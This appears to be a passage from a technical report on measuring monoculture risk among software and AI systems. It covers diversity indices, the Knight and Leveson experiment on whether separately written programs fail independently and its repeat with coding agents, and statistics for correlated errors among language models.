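The methods agree when every similarity is 0 or 1 and differ widely in between. At order 2, the Vendi Score is 1 divided by the average *squared* similarity, so a similarity of 0.5 counts as 0.25. If an analyst uses 0.5 to mean that two products share half their flaws, the Vendi Score will be much higher and more reassuring, and probably misleading.

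Friedman and Dieng object to methods based on average similarity because an average hides structure. Ten other products in which every pair has similarity 0.56 would have the same average over all 100 picks, 0.604, and so the same order-2 number under Leinster and Cobbold's method, 1.66, although they contain no group of eight close relatives. The order-2 Vendi Score separates the two cases, giving 1.81 for the original ten and 2.62 for the others. Leinster and Cobbold's method also separates them, but only at other orders. At infinite order, it gives 1.37 for the original ten and 1.66 for the others.

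The Vendi Score also requires a similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If A is 0.9 similar to B, and B is 0.9 similar to C, but A and C have nothing in common, one eigenvalue is negative and the score is undefined, though Leinster and Cobbold's formula still works. People who fill in a matrix by hand can easily produce such a combination.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on collections of 10,000 items. They varied the number of kinds, the evenness of their shares and the differences between kinds, one at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77 for the order-1 Vendi Score and 0.88 for the best measure, a graph-based one. The most popular measure, average distance between pairs, did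 much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against it. That counts somewhat against Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 number, which also depends only on an average over pairs. But the benchmark tested only rankings of large text collections, so it is no evidence that a score of 4 corresponds to four kinds of system.

### What the similarity matrix should compare

When all products have equal shares, the order-2 number is 1 divided by the average entry in the matrix, so it depends entirely on the similarities the analyst assigns. In the ten-product example, an analyst can get any answer from 1.5 to 10 by changing the similarity among the products on M. Giving the other 17 pairs a similarity of zero is also a judgement. If their similarity is 0.3 instead, perhaps because the three base models learned from much the same text, the answer falls from 1.66 to 1.42.

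Measured distances don't remove the problem, because the analyst still has to convert them into similarities. A common conversion is Z = e^(−ud), where d is the distance and u is a constant the analyst chooses. Suppose the products on M are all at distance 0.2 from one another. With u = 1, their similarity is 0.82 and the effective number is 1.8, but with u = 10, the values are 0.14 and 5.7.

The choice of similarity values can reverse a comparison of diversity. Leinster and Cobbold compare six butterfly species in the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador, using counts from each. If all species are treated as completely distinct, the canopy is more diverse at order 2, by 3.7 to 3.2. If species of the same genus have similarity 0.5, the understorey is more diverse, by 2.8 to 2.4, because most of the canopy's butterflies belong to one genus. Leinster and Cobbold admit that 0.5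 is arbitrary and accept that "diversity is subjective" and depends on which characteristics matter to the user. Someone assessing a monoculture has less freedom than an ecologist, because the characteristic that matters is whether systems fail together.

Code is the easiest thing to compare, but differences in code are weak evidence of differences in behaviour. Baudry and Monperrus describe a study that ran fragments of the Linux kernel on random inputs and found many that always gave the same outputs as one another, most of which were written differently. Finding out whether programs with different code also fail on different inputs requires a separate test.

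Researchers usually compare texts with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. The result depends on the kind of similarity the model was built to detect. When Su and colleagues used an embedding model designed for writing style, the diversity measures could not detect differences in meaning. Two assistants that gave the same wrong answer in different styles might therefore look diverse.

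Researchers can also compare models' internal representations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they are equally useful for every task that depends on that input. However, two representations can be equally useful for one task without containing the same information. For example, two image classifiers could both keep the same information about which animal is in a photograph, while one also keeps information about the background and the other about the lighting. These classifiers could still make the same mistakes, so a difference in representations is no evidence that models are independent. Similar representations are a reason to suspect that models share mistakes,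 but the proof assumes that the rest of each network makes the best possible use of the information, and real networks may not.

In practice, even high measured similarity between two networks' internal activity is unreliable evidence that they compute the same function. A common test measures how well a linear regression can predict one network's internal activity from another's. According to simulations in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), the result depends mainly on how the networks arrange their internal activity, and much less on whether they compute the same function. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark, ReSi, that directly checks whether models with similar representations also make similar predictions. A similarity measure could do well on ReSi and still fail on models from different companies, because the models in each check have the same architecture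 and training data and differ only in their random starting point.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares models by their outputs instead, partly because this works across architectures and for models whose weights are not public. The most direct version uses failures. An evaluator gives every system the same questions, records a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, and computes the correlation φ between each pair of records. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns these correlations into an effective number with a formula from survey sampling:

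n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄),

where k is the number of systems and φ̄ is the average correlation between pairs. This is the same as Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 number for k equally weighted systems, with the failure correlations as the similarity matrix.

Kohli gave nine language models 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Counting by developer gives 7 kinds, or 6.2 at order 2. The average correlation between the models' errors (φ̄) was 0.391, which gives an effective number (n_eff) of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. A second method, equivalent to the Vendi Score at infinite order, gave 2.16. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise n_eff above 1/φ̄, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges.

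The order matters for failure data too. If every pair of Kohli's models had the average correlation, the order-1 Vendi Score would be about 6.1. Someone could calculate that figure correctly and publish it as evidence of diversity. Kohli's 95% confidence interval for the 2.18 figure, 2.07 to 2.31, covers uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models. The correlation also doesn't account for some questions being hard for every model.

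The records must contain failures, not just answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five language models were equivalent to only about 1.6 independent evaluations, with a correlation of roughly 0.52. But that calculation used the models' yes-or-no answers, so it also counted agreement on correct answers as similarity. By this method, five models that were always right would count as only one independent evaluation.

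### The units that earlier studies chose

Hernandez-Castro and Rossman used e^H, the order-1 number, to count operating systems. Nearly all of the 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2013 ran Linux, so their effective number was 1.269, even lower than that of desktop computers. Mobile devices scored 3.29 by operating system and 7.305 by version. For future work, Hernandez-Castro and Rossman suggest using shared lines of code to measure how closely versions are related.

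A similarity matrix shows how much these relationships matter. At order 2, their desktop shares give a diversity of 1.19 when counted by operating system and 2.93 when counted by version. If versions of the same system have a similarity of 0.9, the version figure drops to 1.26, and if they have a similarity of 0.5, to 1.69. Any plausible similarity value removes most of the extra diversity in the version count.

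Other studies used smaller units. One study in Baudry and Monperrus's survey counted the different ways programs use each Java class, or ready-made component. It found 2,460 ways of using String, the class that handles text. The programs use String differently, but they all share it, so a fault in it could affect all of them. Another study looked for repeated code in 6,000 programs. Sequences of up to about 40 tokens (the words and symbols of code) were highly repetitive, but longer ones tended to be unique. The same programs can therefore look uniform or diverse depending on the length of the sequences compared.

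Counting reported bugs or published vulnerabilities comes closer to measuring shared failure, but it misses flaws that nobody has found. A direct test of 13 operating systems built to the POSIX standard is more informative. Even the two most diverse systems had a common failure rate of 9.7% on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Counting products would have given that pair a score of 2, the highest possible for two systems.

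### Choosing an index and publishing it

The order should depend on how the population could fail. If one surviving kind is enough to keep a service running, rare kinds matter and order 0 is reasonable, provided the rare kind can carry the load. If the damage grows with the number of systems lost, order 2 suits flaws that are more likely in popular components, and infinite order suits an attacker who picks the largest target. Pasarkar and Dieng likewise found that the Vendi Score was most sensitive to duplicates at infinite order. Order 1 is mainly useful for comparison with published figures. None of these numbers measures how an attacker moves from machine to machine, which requires an index based on attack paths.

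If the evaluator can test the systems, the evaluator should build the similarity matrix from their failures on realistic inputs. Otherwise, the evaluator can use lineage, but should describe the result as a count of origins.

Leinster and Cobbold recommend publishing results for the whole range of orders, and they find that orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually convey the pattern. With their formula, the regulator could publish this table for the ten assistants:

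| Basis of the count | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Base model | 3 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Similarity of 0.9 among products on M | 3.10 | 2.04 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| Similarity of 0.5 among products on M | 3.78 | 3.00 | 2.63 | 2.22 |

The regulator should publish the matrix with the table, along with the source of each similarity, any formula that converted distances into similarities, and whether the shares count products, users or machines. For a matrix based on failures, readers also need the test questions and a confidence interval. If some entries are unknown, the regulator should report a range. For example, if it could not find out which base models products 6, 7 and 8 use, the order-2 number by base model could be from 1.5, if all three use M, to 3.3, if each uses a model of its own.

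## Testing whether separately written programs fail independently

For monoculture risk, the best evidence that two systems are similar is that they fail on the same inputs. Software engineers have tested for this since the 1980s, using programs that different people wrote to do the same job. Their interest came from N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s in which separately written versions of a program vote on each output. Some systems use only two versions and fall back to a safe state if they disagree. In the 1980s, for example, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

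Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a program must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without failing before we can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand demands. For once in a million, it must handle about 4.6 million. If two separately written programs failed independently, a few thousand tests of each would be enough to support the claim that both fail on the same demand no more than once in a million demands.

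Littlewood and colleagues distinguish diversity in how people work, in the programs they produce, and in how those programs fail. A manager can have people work differently and can check whether their programs differ, but this protects people only if the programs fail differently.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first large experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification.

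The program was part of an imaginary missile-defence system. It received up to 100 radar points on a plane and checked fifteen conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points were too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results using rules supplied with the input to decide whether to launch an interceptor. For each input it had to produce 241 true-or-false results: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15 and the launch decision. A program failed if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

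Knight and Leveson took several precautions against artificial agreement among the programs. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so they rewrote it. They told the students not to discuss the project and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. They supplied a function for comparing decimal numbers so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

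Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in the earlier experiment. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events came every ten minutes, a million of them would equal about twenty years of use.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. The programs averaged 702 failures, or 0.07%.

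### Comparing the failures with independence

Some coincident failures would happen by chance, so Knight and Leveson first calculated how many to expect. Write p_i for the share of inputs on which program i failed. If the programs are independent, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

P_0 = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_27) = 0.981165.

The chance that exactly one fails is the sum, over all the programs, of the chance that this program fails and the others do not:

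P_1 = Σ P_0 × p_i / (1 − p_i) = 0.018708.

In all remaining cases, two or more programs fail:

P_more = 1 − P_0 − P_1 = 0.000127.

Over a million inputs, independence therefore predicts about 127 coincident failures. There were 1,255.

The next step is to find out whether chance could explain the difference. If the programs were independent, the number of coincident failures, K, in n tests would vary around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more)), or about 11.3. The z-statistic is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts:

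z = (K − n × P_more) / √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more)) = (1,255 − 127) / 11.3 ≈ 100.

Knight and Leveson report a test statistic of 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% confidence level. The formula relies on a normal approximation that has problems when failures are this rare, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* notes that these problems don't matter with a gap this large.

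A large z shows that the dependence is real but doesn't measure its strength, because z also grows with the number of tests. The count of 1,255 is a poor measure of strength too, because it counts each input once however many programs failed on it, and eight programs failed on two of the inputs. A better measure is how often an average pair of programs failed together. According to the published counts, an average pair did so on 13 inputs per million, about 36 times as often as the 0.36 that independence predicts. The excess was far larger for the worst pairs. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 of the inputs on which program 8, from Virginia, failed, whereas independence predicts 0.3 shared failures.

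Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 702 inputs per million. When three of the 27 programs were picked at random, at least two of them failed on an average of 37 inputs per million, an improvement by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about one per million, an improvement by a factor of more than 600.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and their preliminary analysis suggested that about half involved two or more programs. For example, students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is either 180 degrees or zero. More than one student forgot the zero case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

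Programs that share a mistake can still fail on different inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of the four fail.

Knight and Leveson suggest two possible reasons for so many shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Compilers and tests may also catch one person's slips more easily than shared misconceptions, which then make up a larger share of the remaining faults. They limited their conclusion to this one application and did not say that N-version programming never works.

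### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main objection was that the programs came from a casual process. Avizienis and his colleagues conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance, and they considered 200 acceptance tests too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only a final screen after the students' own testing, and that their programs were better than those in UCLA's published experiments. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though they conceded that the inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also cited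 a study of eight programs by Leveson and a colleague, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

The critics also said their own results were different. In a UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs, only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. This had happened in their own programs, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code. They found no evidence that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence. A NASA-led group did test 20 programs from a similar process and also rejected independence.

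Another criticism was that Knight and Leveson's specification, at six pages to UCLA's 64, left less room for diversity. Knight and Leveson argue that it left more. They say it was short because it stated only what the program should do, while UCLA's also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which pushed the programmers towards the same design.

One disagreement was about what counts as a failure. The critics said that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most versions make the *same* error. Knight and Leveson counted it as a failure whenever most versions are wrong, because the system then cannot deliver the right answer. Which definition is reasonable depends on the system. A railway can safely turn its signals red when its programs disagree, but an aircraft in flight may have no safe way to stop.

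Knight and Leveson accept that using professional programmers instead of students might produce different results, but not necessarily fewer coincident failures. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults that correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

These objections do not show that the programs fail independently, but the critics were right that the development process matters. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that the average three-version system in the NASA experiment failed only four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process, it failed about 13 times less often, or 58 times when the voting system could also correct errors. Bishop attributes the improvement largely to better programs with fewer common faults. Two correct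 programs can always outvote a faulty third, so raising the share of correct programs helps even when faulty programs tend to fail together.

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

The students' programs failed together even though the students had not copied from one another. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that we should expect this.

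Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Now pick two programs at random, with no connection between them. The chance that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

This is the covariance formula given earlier for systems A and B, except that both programs now come from one population, so the covariance becomes a variance. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So if some inputs are harder than others, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

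Suppose 1% of inputs cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, which is a hundred times lower.

The table compares this example with three others in which a single program is equally reliable:

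| Share of inputs that are hard | Share of programs that fail on a hard input | One program fails | Two programs both fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

In the first row, the programs fail independently because every input is equally hard. In the third row, a majority vote among three programs is no better than a single program, and in the fourth it is worse. If most programs get an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting cannot increase the average failure rate if no input causes more than half of the programs in the population to fail.

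They also show how assuming independence could lead a designer to use too few versions. In one of their examples, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand. A designer who assumed independence would use five versions to get below one failure in a billion, but would need seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee chose these numbers for illustration, since nobody had measured θ for real software.

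The theorem describes the average over all pairs of programs that someone might pick. A particular pair might fail on entirely different inputs, so an operator who already has two programs should test those two instead of assuming that the average applies to them.

### How different methods could do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The second term is then a covariance again, which can be negative, so programs from two different methods can in principle fail together less often than if they failed independently.

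Suppose that method A produces the population in the example above, in which 1% of inputs defeat half of the programs. Method B produces equally reliable programs, but the 1% of inputs that are hard for them may be different. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, a program from A and a program from B fail together on 0.25% of inputs, as before. If half of the hard inputs are shared, they fail together on 0.125%, and if none are shared, they never fail together. They fail together as often as independent programs would when exactly 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, so the methods have to differ a great deal to do better than independence.

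Separately written programs can also show negative dependence, failing together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop describes a test of faults from two programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. Researchers switched individual faults on and off, measured how often each pair caused a coincident failure, and divided that rate by the one independence predicts. The ratio ranged from far above 1 to far below it. In some of the pairs with very low ratios, one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so they could not make both programs wrong on the same input.

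Some of the high ratios were harder to explain, because the faults had little in common. The cause was what Bishop calls error masking. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If it wrongly evaluates one condition, the mistake changes the output only when all the other conditions are false. Two programs with unrelated mistakes therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. For example, suppose each program gets a different condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently, and the remaining conditions are all false on 10% of inputs. Each program then gives a wrong output on about 0.1% of inputs, and both do so on about 0.001%, ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

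Masking could occur in many places in the missile-launch specification, because most of its conditions are met if at least one set of points has some property. Bishop says that masking could make coincident failures in this application ten to a hundred times more frequent. The 36-fold excess among Knight and Leveson's pairs is within that range. Bishop also says that the application may be close to a worst case, so other specifications may produce weaker dependence. However, the NASA programs had little scope for masking and still failed together, mostly because of common mistakes.

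### The same specification given to coding agents

Producing many versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI coding agents can now do it cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed immediately, and only four gave wrong answers.

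On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, but only 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.2).

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether certain sets of three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Programs should find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

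Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The specification is ambiguous about how to measure one of the angles, but its wording about circles, where the main shared fault occurs, is clear, so that fault looks like a common misconception. Using different programming languages didn't prevent the fault. Within each language, the programs had 419 coincident failures, although independence predicted 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Sixteen programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

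Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. Their published counts imply that 18 programs, including the worst one, all failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting helped with the worst program's other 10,050 failures, because almost every other program was right on those inputs and any two partners would outvote it. But a group that contained two or three of the 18 still failed on all 419 shared inputs, because the faulty programs were the majority.

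About 157 of the average of 387 therefore come from the shared failures (18 × 419 / 48), and about 230 come from failures that no other program had, most of them in the worst program. Voting removed all of the 230 but reduced the shared part only from 157 to 131, so nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from outvoting failures that occurred in only one program. The shared part fell little because a single program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared fault, and a group of three has a 31% chance of failing because of it.

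Voting is still useful to someone who can't tell in advance which program is the bad one, because it reduced the number of failures from the worst possible choice from 10,469 to 419. But it left most of the shared failures in place, and those matter most to an operator worried about monoculture.

The two experiments look different depending on the measure:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
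|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 (127 expected) | 429 (115 expected) |
| Average joint failures of a pair | 13 (0.36 expected) | 57 (0.10 expected) |
| Average failures of three programs with voting | 37 | 131 |

The fifth row shows that the agents' programs were further from independence than the students', with an excess of about 550 times compared with 36. The fourth row shows the opposite, with an excess of about 4 times compared with 10. It is misleading because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or eighteen, and because the worst program accounts for most of the 115 expected coincidences. The agents' programs were better on average than the students' individually, but worse in groups of three. The studies generated their random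 inputs differently, so the failure rates are not strictly comparable.

All the agent systems except Codex produced at least one program that failed. An operator who happened to use any of the 11 accepted Codex programs alone would have done better than the average group of three.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

One specification may be unusual, as Bishop warned. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts for each combination. The researchers had removed problems that were too easy or too hard to produce informative failures. They also discarded the 41% of solutions that failed three basic tests.

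They first measured code similarity with CodeBLEU, a score that compares the words in two programs, their grammatical structure and the way data moves through them. The average similarity ranged from 0.41 in Python to 0.58 in C++. In C++, two solutions from the same model scored 0.76 and two from different models scored 0.55. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference. Much of the variety was in how the programs expressed similar underlying structures.

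To test whether the solutions failed together, Nogueira and colleagues compared them in pairs. Suppose there are T tests, program i fails F_i of them and program j fails F_j. If the failures are spread at random over the tests, the expected number of shared failures is

E = F_i × F_j / T.

If O is the observed number, the statistic is

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T² (T − 1)).

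For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, E is 0.9 and √V is 0.7. If they fail the same three, Z is 2.1 / 0.7, or 3. Knight and Leveson's statistic gives one result for the whole population, but Z gives a result for each pair and accounts for how many tests each program fails.

The average Z was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. Z varied a lot by model. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least correlated pair, averaged 0.80, while some pairs of weak models reached 2.40. Prompts again had almost no effect.

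On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, the average rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs, but most of the rise could come from the larger number of tests. Z equals the ordinary correlation φ between two programs' failure records multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, and two programs that fail exactly the same tests score 3 with ten tests and about 4.5 with 21. The statistic also treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so, like Knight and Leveson's, it counts shared difficulty as dependence. Studies of language models' answers often try to separate shared difficulty from dependence.

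The researchers also read about 650 faulty solutions to fifteen of the problems. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs can therefore share a misconception without failing on the same tests. Voting may still work then, but a different set of inputs could expose more of the shared flaw.

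Finally, Nogueira and colleagues measured how much voting helped. They counted a group as reliable on a problem only if its majority passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains look small, but there was not much room for improvement. They therefore calculated redundancy effectiveness, which is the share of the possible gain that voting achieved:

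effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if independent − average reliability of one program).

The effectiveness of voting is the gain in reliability it produces divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if single programs are reliable on 80% of problems, voting raises this to 84%, and independence would have raised it to 90%, the effectiveness is 4/10, or 0.4. The measured effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five, but only 0.27 when all three programs came from the same model. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and mixing prompts hardly helped.

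The least correlated pair of models had the highest effectiveness, at 0.59 for groups of three, but high effectiveness does not mean high reliability. The best single model, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 for reliability, while the best combination, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, so stronger ones might do better. They recommend that anyone considering several versions first measure the best single model.

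## Measuring whether language models make the same mistakes

The regulator with ten customer-service assistants can ask all ten the same thousand questions and record every answer. How often two assistants agree mostly reflects how accurate they are, because better models agree more even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Two unconnected models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. At 99% accuracy they match on 98%, and at 50% accuracy on only half.

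*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models on one public leaderboard. The accuracy of the two models in a pair, together with whether the same company made both, explained about 86% of the variation in how often pairs agreed. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so a test for hidden similarity has to look at their mistakes and compare them with what chance would produce.

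### Three corrections for accuracy

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions. Each model gets 100 wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. On 30 of those 50, they choose the same wrong answer. Both models are right on 850 questions.

Error consistency uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's ratings. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p_1 and p_2, independent models would match on a share

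c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2),

and error consistency is the share of the remaining possible agreement that actually occurred:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

In the example, c_obs is 0.90 and c_exp is 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A score of 0 means the models match as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. When two models are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation φ between their failure records.

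Kim and colleagues count how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. If a question has K options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they agree with probability 1/(K − 1). Here the models chose the same answer on 30 of the 50 questions both got wrong, or 60%, compared with the 33% expected by chance with four options.

CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, combines the two ideas. It comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it can use the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice. The observed agreement is

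c_obs = average over questions of Σ p_1(o) p_2(o),

where the sum runs over the options o. This is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄_1 p̄_2 + (1 − p̄_1)(1 − p̄_2) × average of 1/(K − 1),

where p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option. The last step is the same as for error consistency. If only the final answers are available, the evaluator gives the chosen option a probability of 1.

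| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 above chance |
| CAPA, from final answers | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Each of these measures can mislead. Error consistency (κ) cannot reach 1 when the models differ in accuracy. If one model is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 40%, including every question the first gets wrong, κ is only 0.29, although the second is useless as a backup for the first. The rate of agreement when both models are wrong does not account for how often both are wrong. Two models that are both wrong on only one question in a thousand score 100% if they give the same wrong answer to it.

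CAPA can be low even for identical models if they split their probability between answers. For example, suppose a model always puts 60% probability on one of two options, and that option is correct half the time. Two copies of this model have a CAPA of 0.04, but if both always output the more probable option, they make exactly the same mistakes. Evaluators of finished products should therefore compute CAPA from the answers the products actually give.

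Similar mistakes also do not prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different algorithms but always produce the same output. This matters less to an operator than to someone studying the brain, because the operator has to deal with shared failures whatever causes them.

Researchers applied the method to 16 image classifiers and to people, using line drawings, silhouettes and pictures with misleading textures. The classifiers' mistakes were more consistent with one another than people's were. On two of the three sets of images, the consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero. The classifiers had various architectures, but all had been trained on the same images.

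### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to published answers from two leaderboards. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. They took another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Same answer when both are wrong | Random choice among wrong answers |
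|---|---|---|
| Helm | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more than chance predicts, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally attractive, but question writers usually try to make at least one of them tempting. Suppose each model that errs on a four-option question independently has a 75% chance of choosing the same tempting answer. Two wrong models will then agree 59% of the time, just under the Helm figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that some questions are harder, but they leave a measure that allows for this to future work.

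Every pair faced the same questions, so tempting wrong answers cannot easily explain why some pairs agree much more than others. The strangest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four of some 3,100. Two Meta models known to be related agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the Google and Writer models. A regulator who found such a pair would have good reason to run the lineage tests described earlier.

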